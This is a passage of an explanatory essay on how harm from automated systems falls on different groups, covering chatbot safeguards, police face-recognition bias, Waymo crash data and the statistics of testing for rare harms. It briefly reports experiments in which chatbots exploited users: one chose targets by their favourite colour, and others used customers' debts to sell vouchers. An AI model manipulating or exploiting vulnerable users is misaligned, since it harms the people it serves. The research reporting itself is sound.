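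Individual cases are hard to interpret for the same reason. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports on the death of a 29-year-old woman who had told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but had not told her therapist, her parents or her best friend. In such a case, the chatbot may have the only chance to direct the person to help. But her confiding in the chatbot does not show that its answers contributed to her death, or that better answers would have prevented it.

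Stronger evidence would come from comparing similar people who used different versions of a chatbot. For example, if a company released an update to a random half of its users first, researchers could compare what happened to each half. OpenAI's published results cover only the quality of the responses, so they don't show how many users came to less harm after its update.

Even a good comparison could hide who is helped and who is harmed. If talking to a chatbot prevented a crisis for 100 people and brought one on for 100 others, the average effect would be zero, but different people would suffer the crises. To detect this, researchers would have to look separately at groups such as people with a history of psychosis or people who have nobody else to talk to.

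### Who pays for stricter safeguards

A developer can protect vulnerable users by giving more cautious responses to anyone who seems at risk. OpenAI, for example, sends some sensitive conversations to safer models. But detecting rare problems produces many false alarms. OpenAI compares this detection to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

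Suppose a chatbot has one million users and 0.15 percent of them are at risk. If a detector finds 90 percent of those at risk and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, it flags 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly. Nearly nine in ten people who get the cautious version don't need it. This may be acceptable if the cautious version merely adds a helpline number. It is harder to justify if the chatbot stops discussing a novel about suicide or refuses to answer a nurse's question about overdoses.

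Age prediction works in a similar way. The system estimates whether someone is under 18 from how they use a chatbot, and applies stricter settings if so. Suppose 100,000 of a million users are under 18, and the system recognises 90 percent of them but mistakes 5 percent of adults for children. Then 10,000 children get the adult version and 45,000 adults get the stricter one. The developer could apply the stricter settings whenever the system is unsure. If that reduced the number of missed children to 2,000 but raised the share of misclassified adults to 20 percent, it would protect 8,000 more children and restrict 135,000 more adults, or about 17 more adults for each additional child protected.

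Those adults could perhaps prove their age with an identity document, but would give up some privacy. The burden may also fall repeatedly on the same people, because if the system relies on writing style or interests, an adult who writes like a teenager will probably get the wrong settings every time. A safeguard that reduces one concentration of harm can therefore create another, though usually a much milder one.

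### One threshold for every face

British police use face recognition to identify people in images from security cameras, phones and doorbells. The software compares the image with custody photographs and gives each photograph a similarity score. Officers then see the highest-scoring photographs above a threshold. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of independent tests, police run about 25,000 of these searches a month on a national database of about 19 million images. At the setting police use, the software finds the right person in more than 99 percent of searches if that person is in the database.

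That figure leaves out searches for people who aren't in the database. Any match from such a search is false, and the person wrongly matched may come under suspicion. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) also measured this error. The laboratory collected photographs of 401 volunteers and ran 3,914 searches for people whose photographs were missing from a test database. The database held about 180,000 police images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men.

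Raising the threshold reduced false matches in every group, but the rates differed enormously:

| Threshold | Right person found | False matches, all | White men | White women | Asian men | Asian women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 38.6% | 48.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 15.8% | 20.9% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
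| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false match rate averaged 2.7 percent, but it was 0.04 percent for White people and 9.9 percent for Black women. Black women were 60 of the 401 volunteers. If each volunteer accounted for about the same number of searches, searches for Black women produced about 55 percent of the false matches. By age, the rate was 5.2 percent for people in their twenties and 0.1 percent for those over 41.

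A single threshold can produce such differences because the software rates photographs of two different people as more similar in some groups than in others. In a hypothetical example with two groups, the highest score for a wrong photograph follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08 and an average of 0.60 in the first group and 0.70 in the second. A threshold of 0.8 then gives false match rates of 0.6 percent and 10.6 percent, a ratio of 17. At 0.9, the rates fall to about 0.009 percent and 0.6 percent, but the ratio rises to 70. The higher threshold makes both groups safer, but the remaining false matches are more concentrated in the second group.

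The laboratory found the same pattern. As the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.75, the gap between Black women and White men shrinks from 63 percentage points to 37, while the ratio rises from about 9 to 24. Whether inequality has increased therefore depends on whether it is measured by the gap or the ratio.

A threshold of 0.9 eliminated false matches in the test but created an inequality in missed matches. The software found the right person in 98 percent of searches for Asian people, 91 percent for White people and 87 percent for Black people. Misses also do harm, mainly to victims of crimes that police fail to solve. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased version of the system after complaining that a more accurate one produced fewer potential suspects. So investigators had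 a reason to accept more false matches, while the risk fell on people in the database.

The person at risk is someone in the database who looks like the person in the security camera image. Most false matches are with someone of the same ethnicity and gender as the person in the image, so the harm also depends on whom the police are searching for. When the laboratory adjusted its results to match the ethnicity and gender of people arrested in England and Wales, the share of Black women among the top false matches at a threshold of 0.7 fell from 37 to 9 percent, and the share of White men rose from 4 to 29 percent. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people in the searches can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

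The bias still matters. In the arrest data, Black women account for about 1 percent of the people in those six groups and White men for 69 percent. Black women's share of the false matches is therefore about nine times their share of arrests, while White men's is less than half of theirs. Counting false matches alone would make White men look like the worst-affected group, only because police search for them much more often.

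The test does not show how many innocent people police investigated. A trained operator and an investigating officer must review each possible match, and the laboratory did not test how well they correct the software's mistakes. The real database has about a hundred times as many images, which creates more opportunities for false matches, and camera footage may be worse than the mostly good photographs in the test. The estimate for Black women comes from only 60 people, so its margin of error is roughly 5 percentage points either way.

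The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, heard about the bias only a week before the report was published, even though it was in regular contact with the Home Office and police, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Police were also using version 5.5 of the software when version 5.9 was available, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, which quotes the manufacturer as saying that later versions were much less biased.

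The Home Office has since bought a different algorithm, made by Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of its tests reports that some settings combine high accuracy with no significant variation between demographic groups. This is good evidence that police don't have to choose between accuracy and more equal error rates. But a test can find no significant variation even when the groups' risks differ. With the old algorithm at a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory considered the differences too small to be statistically significant, although Black women had a false match rate of 1.2 percent and four of the other five groups had a rate of zero. Showing that small risks are equal would take a much larger test.

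The risk falls on different people when police use live face recognition, which compares passers-by on camera with a watchlist. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* defines a false positive as a match for someone in the video who isn't on the watchlist. If false matches again tend to pair people from the same group, a watchlist made up mostly of young Black men would put young Black passers-by at greater risk, even with an unbiased algorithm. According to Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026), the force does not normally collect demographic data on its watchlists, so it can't routinely check for this.

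### Driverless cars and other road users

Waymo publishes unusually detailed figures about its taxis, which had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. Waymo estimates that over that distance they had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

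The reductions differed by type of crash, and the overall totals below are approximate:

| Crashes with any injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
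| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |

These figures show no sign that Waymo reduced its average by protecting passengers at the expense of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who have little protection in a crash. Waymo had fewer injury crashes than expected with human drivers, and crashes involving those three groups made up a smaller share of them, 13 percent compared with about 20 percent.

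Waymo also had fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers in all five cities, with the smallest reduction, 65 percent, in Los Angeles. The human rate ranged from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's ranged only from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles.

Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes were front to rear, mostly because other drivers run into Waymo's cars from behind, an independent study suggests. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. They judged from each crash's description whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. The Waymo car was the one behind in only two of the 15 two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes that met this test.

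Overall, Teoh and colleagues found 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than with human drivers. But Waymo had driven only about 50 million miles in that period, too few to show how the benefit was shared:

| Crashes with | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Cyclists | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
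| Motorcyclists | 1 | 0.40 | 0.06 to 2.81 |

The cyclist figure doesn't show that Waymo was worse for cyclists. Waymo had three such crashes, and human drivers would have had about two and a half over the same distance. The data fit anything from a large improvement to a rate more than three times as high. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found no statistically significant increase in any of 11 crash types after 56.7 million miles, but with so few crashes, it could easily have missed a moderate increase in a rare type. Waymo's newer results cover nearly five times as many miles and are much clearer. They come from the company itself, but it publishes the underlying data so that others can check its calculations.

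The comparison has other limits. Waymo assumes that police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes with human drivers, so it raises the human rate. Without that correction, the overall reduction would still be about 74 percent. The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the reduction is smaller for a passenger whose alternative is a careful, sober driver. There are still too few miles to compare deaths separately.

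The published rates count crashes, not injured people, so a crash that injures five people counts the same as one that injures a single person. Waymo announced in September 2026 that at least 841 people had avoided injury, but it got this number by assuming one injured person for each crash avoided. Some of the benefit also comes from cars with nobody inside, which have no passengers to injure but can still hit someone outside. Teoh and colleagues found that the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes they analysed.

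Other companies' cars may have quite different records. Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because no other company had published adequate mileage figures. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for improvements to the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles. The study recommends that all companies report their mileage by month and place, which would at least allow local comparisons.

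### Children at school buses

Waymo's tables have a row for pedestrians but none for children. A child who steps out from behind a bus is in a different situation from an adult at a crossing, so a large reduction for pedestrians overall does not show that the risk to children fell by as much. Five more injury crashes, all involving children near school buses, would have raised Waymo's total from about 183 to 188, and the reduction would still round to 82 percent.

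Waymo's failures to stop for school buses are a reason to look at this group separately. In the United States, drivers must normally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights while children get on or off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that in December the company agreed to a recall but refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend its service in school districts. The company believed that recent software updates had solved the problem.

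The recall did not completely stop Waymo vehicles from illegally passing school buses. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reported that the Austin school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, including one on January 12, after the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated that case. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car was the first vehicle to stop, then asked a remote human assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while children were boarding.

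Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers make this mistake too. To compare how often each kind of driver makes it, investigators would need to know how many times each came across a stopped bus. Rates per mile are of little use here. A car that met a stopped bus once every 10,000 miles and illegally passed one in a hundred, putting children at risk each time, would commit only one violation per million miles.

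A software fault also affects many cars at once. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, any of which could make the same error when it met a school bus. One good update can also correct them all, which is impossible with human drivers, but it is still unclear whether Waymo's update did so. In November 2026, NHTSA began a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the company said it had finished updating its cars.

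The counts are not entirely consistent. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026, according to the same article. That may mean the problem is under control, although schools were closed for part of that time.

The January case involved no crash, so it did not count toward Waymo's crash rate. Investigators could reconstruct what happened because the bus's cameras recorded the vehicles passing it.

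## How finely harm can be measured

A developer would have to measure each person's risk before limiting it. The figures for ChatGPT, police face searches and Waymo compare large groups, and people within each group differ in ways that affect their risk. Measuring those differences takes more information about people and far more tests than measuring an average.

### The same advice for different people

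Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested how much the safety of advice depends on who receives it. They put 48 general questions about health and money, based on Reddit posts, to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in healthcare and financial advice invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, giving 14 facts about each, such as age, income, debts and health. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored every answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), for a generic user and for particular clients.

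| Advice | Model | Generic user | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Health | GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

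The answers were the same in every column. For highly vulnerable clients, the scores fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe").

One question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The answer was to eat a bit less and weigh oneself once or twice a week, which is reasonable advice for most people. But for one client, a 17-year-old girl who had recently regained weight after anorexia, these habits could trigger a relapse. The answer included advice for people with a history of disordered eating to consult a professional, but only at the end.

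People often tell a chatbot something about themselves, so Kempermann and colleagues next added one, three or five of the client's facts to each question. They tested both the facts professionals considered most relevant to safety and the facts regular chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists were largely similar, and which one they used made no significant difference. For highly vulnerable clients, adding the five most relevant facts cut the gap between the two scores by about half or more in finance, to between 0.7 and 0.9 points. In health, a gap of 1.3 to 1.4 points remained.

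Part of the gap may come from o3's instructions, which let it score an answer one point lower than its other rules suggested for highly vulnerable users, and one point higher for users with low vulnerability. If o3 always made these adjustments, they would account for about half of the original two-point drop and most of the gap that remained after five facts.

Kempermann and colleagues call their study exploratory. They did not check o3's scores against those of human experts, and they used only three clients for each level of vulnerability in each theme. They also tested single questions, without follow-ups or any memory of earlier conversations. The professionals did not always agree on which facts matter. Agreement between their rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.84 for questions about debt but only 0.15 for questions about substance use and other risky habits.

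### How many tests a rare harm needs

A developer can't compare a safety score of 3 with a harm budget, because the score is not a probability. The comparison requires a harm rate, and low rates are hard to establish.

Suppose a developer tests a system *n* times for one group and sees no harm. If the true harm rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound, *U*, is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

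(1 − *U*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *U* ≈ 3/*n*

If n independent tests produce no harmful responses, the harm rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this bound in 1983, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AI safety tests. A perfect result on AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 harmful requests, shows only that the harm rate is below about 0.57 percent. Certifying a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean tests, and 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

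Testing a separate limit for each group requires 30,000 tests per group, or three million for 100 groups. Even then, if every group's true rate were exactly at the limit, about five of the 100 would pass by luck. To keep the chance of even one group passing by luck below 5 percent, the developer would need about 76,000 clean tests per group.

A system that is safer than the limit can also fail the testing. If its true harm rate is 1 in 30,000, a third of the limit, it has a 63 percent chance of at least one failure in 30,000 tests. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, it needs a true rate of about 1 in 285,000. The developer can instead allow one failure in about 47,000 tests, or two in about 63,000.

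These numbers assume that the tests are independent and resemble actual use. Thirty thousand rewordings of 100 situations may provide little more evidence than 100 tests, and 100 tests with no failures show only that the rate is below 3 percent. A developer could instead sample real conversations, but if a group makes up 1 in 1,000 users, a random sample would need about 30 million conversations to include 30,000 of theirs.

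A person or a model must also recognise the harm. An automatic judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 would raise about 30 false alarms in 30,000 tests, ten times the number of harms it would find in a system exactly at the limit. A judge that misses half of all harmful answers doubles the number of clean tests required.

Kaur allows that safety tests can be useful. If 299 tests all come back clean, they rule out a harm rate of 1 percent or more with 95 percent confidence. For rarer harms, testers can look for weaknesses deliberately. In Kaur's illustration, an attack succeeds 90 percent of the time against a dangerous model and 10 percent of the time against an acceptable one. If one attack fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. With ordinary prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds as much between harm rates of 1 in 1,000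 and 1 in 2,000. But testers rarely know an attack's success rates in advance, and a successful attack doesn't show how often real users will come to harm.

### Which group's risk?

A developer who can afford all these tests still has to choose the groups. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, illustrates this reference class problem with the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. An analyst could use the death rate for people of Sam's age and sex, or also take into account smoking, diet and exercise, and each choice may give a different figure. Adding details makes the comparison group more like Sam but also smaller, until Sam is the only person left.

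Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate the problem with a rodeo attended by 1,000 people, only 10 of whom paid. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Only Alfred is both a Scout and a Canadian. The probability that he got in without paying is 99 percent based on the whole crowd, 10 percent based on the Scouts and 33 percent based on the Canadians.

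The totals happen to settle this case, though real data seldom do so this neatly. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only 10 people paid in total, so at least one of them was both a Scout and a Canadian. That can only be Alfred, so the probability that he didn't pay is zero, which differs from the estimate based on each of the three groups.

A group's harm rate also shows little about how risk varies among its members. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) discusses a sample of 116 offenders in one risk category, 35 percent of whom reoffended. Each of them might have had a 35 percent risk, or about a third might have been certain to reoffend and the rest certain not to. The outcomes fit both possibilities, because each person either reoffends or doesn't.

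Dawid offers a partial solution. If two forecasters have the same information, and each one's probabilities match the actual frequencies in every subset that can be picked out using that information, their probabilities must nearly agree in the long run. Individual risk then has a definite value, but only relative to that information, and usually nobody can compute it. A rule that limits individual risk would therefore have to specify which information counts.

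### Attributes that look fair one at a time

Checking a few obvious groups is not enough, because a system can look fair on each of two attributes but not on their combination. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a system that selects every black man and every white woman, but no black women or white men. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, the system selects half of each race and half of each sex.

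The same thing can happen with harm. Suppose a chatbot has 40,000 users and harms 40 of them:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0 of 10,000 | 20 of 10,000 | 20 of 20,000 |
| 40 and over | 20 of 10,000 | 0 of 10,000 | 20 of 20,000 |
| Total | 20 of 20,000 | 20 of 20,000 | 40 of 40,000 |

The rate of harm is 1 in 1,000 for both younger and older people, and also for both men and women. But younger women and older men each face a risk of 1 in 500, and everyone else faces no risk.

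With more attributes, harm can be much more concentrated. Suppose users are described by ten yes-or-no attributes and all 1,024 combinations are equally common. If the system harms only people who answer yes to everything and people who answer no to everything, the yes and no groups for any single attribute still have equal rates of harm. But the two harmed groups, less than 0.2 percent of users, have 512 times the average risk. Kearns and colleagues found less extreme cases of this when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data.

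Checking every combination would take about 31 million tests for 1,024 groups at 30,000 clean tests each, and each additional yes-or-no attribute would double that number. Kearns and colleagues prove that searching a large family of groups for a violation is computationally hard in the worst case, although ordinary learning methods often succeed in practice. In one dataset, the researchers searched groups defined by combinations of 18 attributes.

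Their measure of unfairness multiplies the difference in rates by the group's share of the population. This makes the search statistically easier but gives small groups little weight. If a system harmed half of a group that made up 1 in 1,000 people, and almost nobody else, the measure would be only about 0.0005.

No system that harms anyone could meet a limit on the harm rate of every conceivable group. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassifies. Similarly, the people a system has harmed form a group with a harm rate of 100 percent, so a limit has to define groups by characteristics that people had before the harm.

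### What can be guaranteed to each person

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure, giving a range that should contain the actual drop 95 percent of the time. If this is an average over all patients, the doctor could be wrong about every patient under 25, for example if those patients are 5 percent of the total and the ranges are right for everyone else.

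Patients would prefer a 95 percent guarantee for someone with their exact characteristics. Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) and work by Lei and Wasserman show that no useful method can give that guarantee without assumptions about the data. If characteristics such as weight vary continuously, no past patient matches a new one exactly, and the new patient might be an exception to every pattern in the data. A method that allows for this must give ranges of infinite average length.

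A developer can't rule out danger to one particular person by testing on other people, however many tests it runs, unless similar people face similar risks. That assumption is often reasonable, but it can fail in language models. In one experiment by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot selected which users to exploit based only on their favourite colour.

Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, covering every group above a certain size, whoever its members are. They proved that there is essentially no better way to achieve it than to make the average much stricter. For harm, the arithmetic is simple. If the average harm rate is at most *d*, then in a group that makes up a share *s* of the population

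harm rate in the group ≤ *d*/*s*

The group reaches this maximum only if it bears all the harm. Guaranteeing a rate below 1 in 10,000 in every group of at least 1 percent therefore requires an average below 1 in a million. An average limit this strict protects even the groups of that size that nobody has thought of. But it allows only a hundredth as much total harm as a limit of 1 in 10,000 for each of 100 named groups, which could make the system much less useful.

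Guarantees for a chosen list of groups are more practical. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) reports a simulation in which a method with a limit of 0.5 on average loss kept the overall average at 0.497, but the hardest group's average was 1.091. Setting the system's caution separately for each group brought every group's average close to 0.5. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem and Pontes, 2026) studies models that can decline to answer. After a mild change in the mix of groups, the standard method exceeded the overall risk budget in up to 47 percent of trials. The paper's own method, which sets limits for groups and subgroups together, had no violations on one benchmark for the two most accurate of the three models tested.

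Finer groups each have less data. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* describes an experiment with 100 data points and eight possible answers. The system lists every answer it can't rule out, and should omit the right one at most 10 percent of the time. With one setting for everyone, it omitted the right answer for a rare group 12.1 percent of the time. Splitting the data into eight separate cells reduced this to 0.5 percent, but the lists grew to an average of 6.3 answers because cells with little data needed very cautious settings. Using overlapping groups instead gave an error rate of 6.2 percent and lists of 4.6 answers.

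Overlapping groups also help predict risk. Multicalibration requires the average predicted risk in each group to match the group's actual rate, within a small margin. Roth and Tolbert describe an algorithm that finds a group for which the predictions are wrong, corrects them and repeats. Each correction reduces the model's squared error, which can't go below zero, so the process must end. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but much faster as the rarest group shrinks or the margin narrows.

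A multicalibrated model can still be wrong about Alfred, because it only has to be right on average about Scouts and about Canadians. But if two models disagree substantially about many people, the actual rate among those people as a group will show that at least one model is wrong. In an example by Roth and Tolbert, about 34,000 data points are enough to make two models agree to within 5 percentage points for 95 percent of people.

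That margin is useful for predicting hospital readmissions but far too wide for rare harms. If everyone's true risk is below 1 in 1,000, a model that predicts zero for everybody is always within 5 percentage points. Agreement to within 1 in 10,000 would take trillions of data points by the same formula, though this is an upper limit on the data needed, and better methods might need far less.

These methods measure harm or adjust a system's caution after training. Training a separate policy for each of many overlapping groups is harder.

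### The cost in privacy

By using invented clients, researchers can test a chatbot without collecting anyone's personal details. But to measure how often vulnerable people come to harm, or to treat them more carefully, a developer has to know who they are. The profiles that Kempermann and colleagues used include religion, ethnicity, debts, disabilities and family situation, which many people would not want a company to store.

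Removing names would not make such profiles anonymous. If each of the 14 facts had just five possible values, there would be 6.1 billion combinations, more than seven for each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. Many profiles would probably fit only one person. The details that make a risk estimate more accurate for Sam also make Sam easier to recognise.

Vulnerable people give up the most privacy when they disclose their health. A healthy person reveals little, but a teenager recovering from anorexia has to reveal her medical history. If she doesn't, the chatbot has no reason to treat her differently from other users, and she may get the diet plan. A developer could try to infer her condition from what she writes, but she may not have agreed to that, and OpenAI's comparison with testing for a rare disease suggests there would be many false alarms.

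Information about who is vulnerable can also help someone exploit them. The customer-service assistants that Jiang and colleagues tested used customers' money troubles to promote an airline's voucher. A company that records which users are lonely, gullible or in debt could use that information to protect them or to sell them things more effectively. Knowing who is at risk may also change the company's moral duties towards them.

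Kempermann and colleagues suggest that people could donate their conversations for research, and point to European rules that give approved researchers access to data from very large online platforms. Donation works best for services with the most users. Suppose 1 in 1,000 users belongs to a vulnerable group and 1 percent of them agree to donate. A service with 800 million users would have 8,000 donors from the group, who could supply 30,000 conversations if each gave about four. A service with a million users would have only ten such donors. At either service, the people with the most sensitive histories might be the least willing to donate, so the measured harm rate could be too low.

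## Limits on the worst outcomes

A developer can also try to prevent serious harm without collecting profiles, by measuring the worst outcomes, whoever they happen to, and limiting those instead of the average. Researchers have proposed several such limits. They are stricter in some ways than a limit on the average, but most still combine everyone's outcomes into one distribution.

### Alternatives to a limit on the average

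The main alternatives set different requirements for the cost of a response or a run:

| Limit | Requirement | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Average | The average cost is at most *d* | How the cost is spread |
| Chance constraint | The probability of a cost above *t* is at most *p* | How far above *t* the worst costs are |
| CVaR | The average of the worst fraction *a* of costs is at most *d* | How the cost is spread within that fraction |
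| Every response | No response costs more than *d* | Costs below *d* |
| High-confidence average | The average cost is at most *d*, with a stated level of confidence | How the cost is spread |
| First-order stochastic dominance | For every level, a cost above that level is no more likely than with a reference model | How harmful the reference model is |

A chance constraint limits how often harm exceeds a threshold *t*, so an insult and a fatal overdose count the same if both exceed it. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) gives later harms full weight in its chance constraint, because in many engineering problems a future threat matters as much as a present one.

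*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reports that chance constraints are hard to optimise directly, so most researchers simplify them. One method limits the expected number of times the system enters an unsafe state. This number is never less than the probability of entering one at least once, so limiting it also limits that probability, but the constraint is again on an average.

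Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, up to a chosen fraction. In the earlier example, nine responses have a cost of −5 and one has a cost of +15. The average is −3, but CVaR for the worst 10 percent is 15, because the nine safe responses are outside that 10 percent and can't offset the unsafe one. For the worst 20 percent it is only 5, since one safe response is now included. A CVaR limit also implies a chance constraint. If the worst 1 percent of costs average at most *t*, no more than 1 percent of costs can be above *t*. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) suggests using such a limit in medicine to control rare but severe side effects.

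The strictest option is to limit every response, which RePO approximates with its penalty on positive costs. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how this differs from limiting the average, using a system that can repeatedly go left, gaining one unit of reward and doing one unit of damage each time, or go right and stop. If no run may do more than 5 units of damage, the best policy goes left five times and then stops. If only the average is limited to 5, the paper's best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Both policies earn 5 units of reward on average, but under the average limit, one run in six does no damage and about one in 38 does 20 units or more.

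The system has to track the damage it has done in order to stop after five units. *Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining budget to the information the system uses to choose its actions. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. Its method, InferenceGuard, subtracts the harm scored for each piece of text from the budget as the model writes. The scores are never negative, so a harmless passage can't refill the budget. Once the budget runs out, a large penalty steers the search towards other continuations.

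Ji and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for this method stays within the budget with probability one. In their tests, 91.04 percent of responses were safe with Alpaca-7B and 100 percent with Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training. Unlike the optimal policy, the working method can only choose among the continuations it finds, so it cannot select a safe one if all of them are harmful.

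### High confidence about the same average

A model can also pass a test of its average cost by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this problem with a method called HC-RLHF. It divides the prompts into two sets and trains a model on the first set, using a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the average cost. It then scores the model's responses to the second set and calculates an upper bound:

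upper bound = sample average + *k* × standard deviation ÷ √*n*

Here *n* is the number of test responses and *k* depends on the required confidence. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

In one experiment, Chittepu and colleagues allowed a 10 percent chance of returning a model that broke the limit. None of the 30 trials returned such a model. By the calculation used earlier for clean tests, 30 successes are just enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 10 percent. In another experiment, with one trial at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

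These results concern the same quantity that Safe RLHF constrains, the expected cost over all prompts and responses. The standard deviation in the bound measures uncertainty about that average, and its effect shrinks as the test uses more data. HC-RLHF can therefore give a developer high confidence that the average is within the limit even if a small group bears all the harm.

The safety test can also miss rare harms. The second experiment's safety test used 4,000 prompts. With one response to each, a failure that happens once in 10,000 responses has a 67 percent chance of not appearing, and then it adds nothing to the average or the standard deviation. The bound assumes that the sample average roughly follows a bell curve, which is a poor assumption when a few enormous harms determine the average. It also assumes that people will send the same mix of prompts in actual use as in the test.

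High confidence can be combined with a tail limit. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) limit the CVaR of human harm ratings. For each prompt, their system draws responses until an automatic harm score falls below a cutoff. They choose the cutoff using prompts that also have human ratings, so that an upper bound on CVaR is within the limit with 95 percent confidence.

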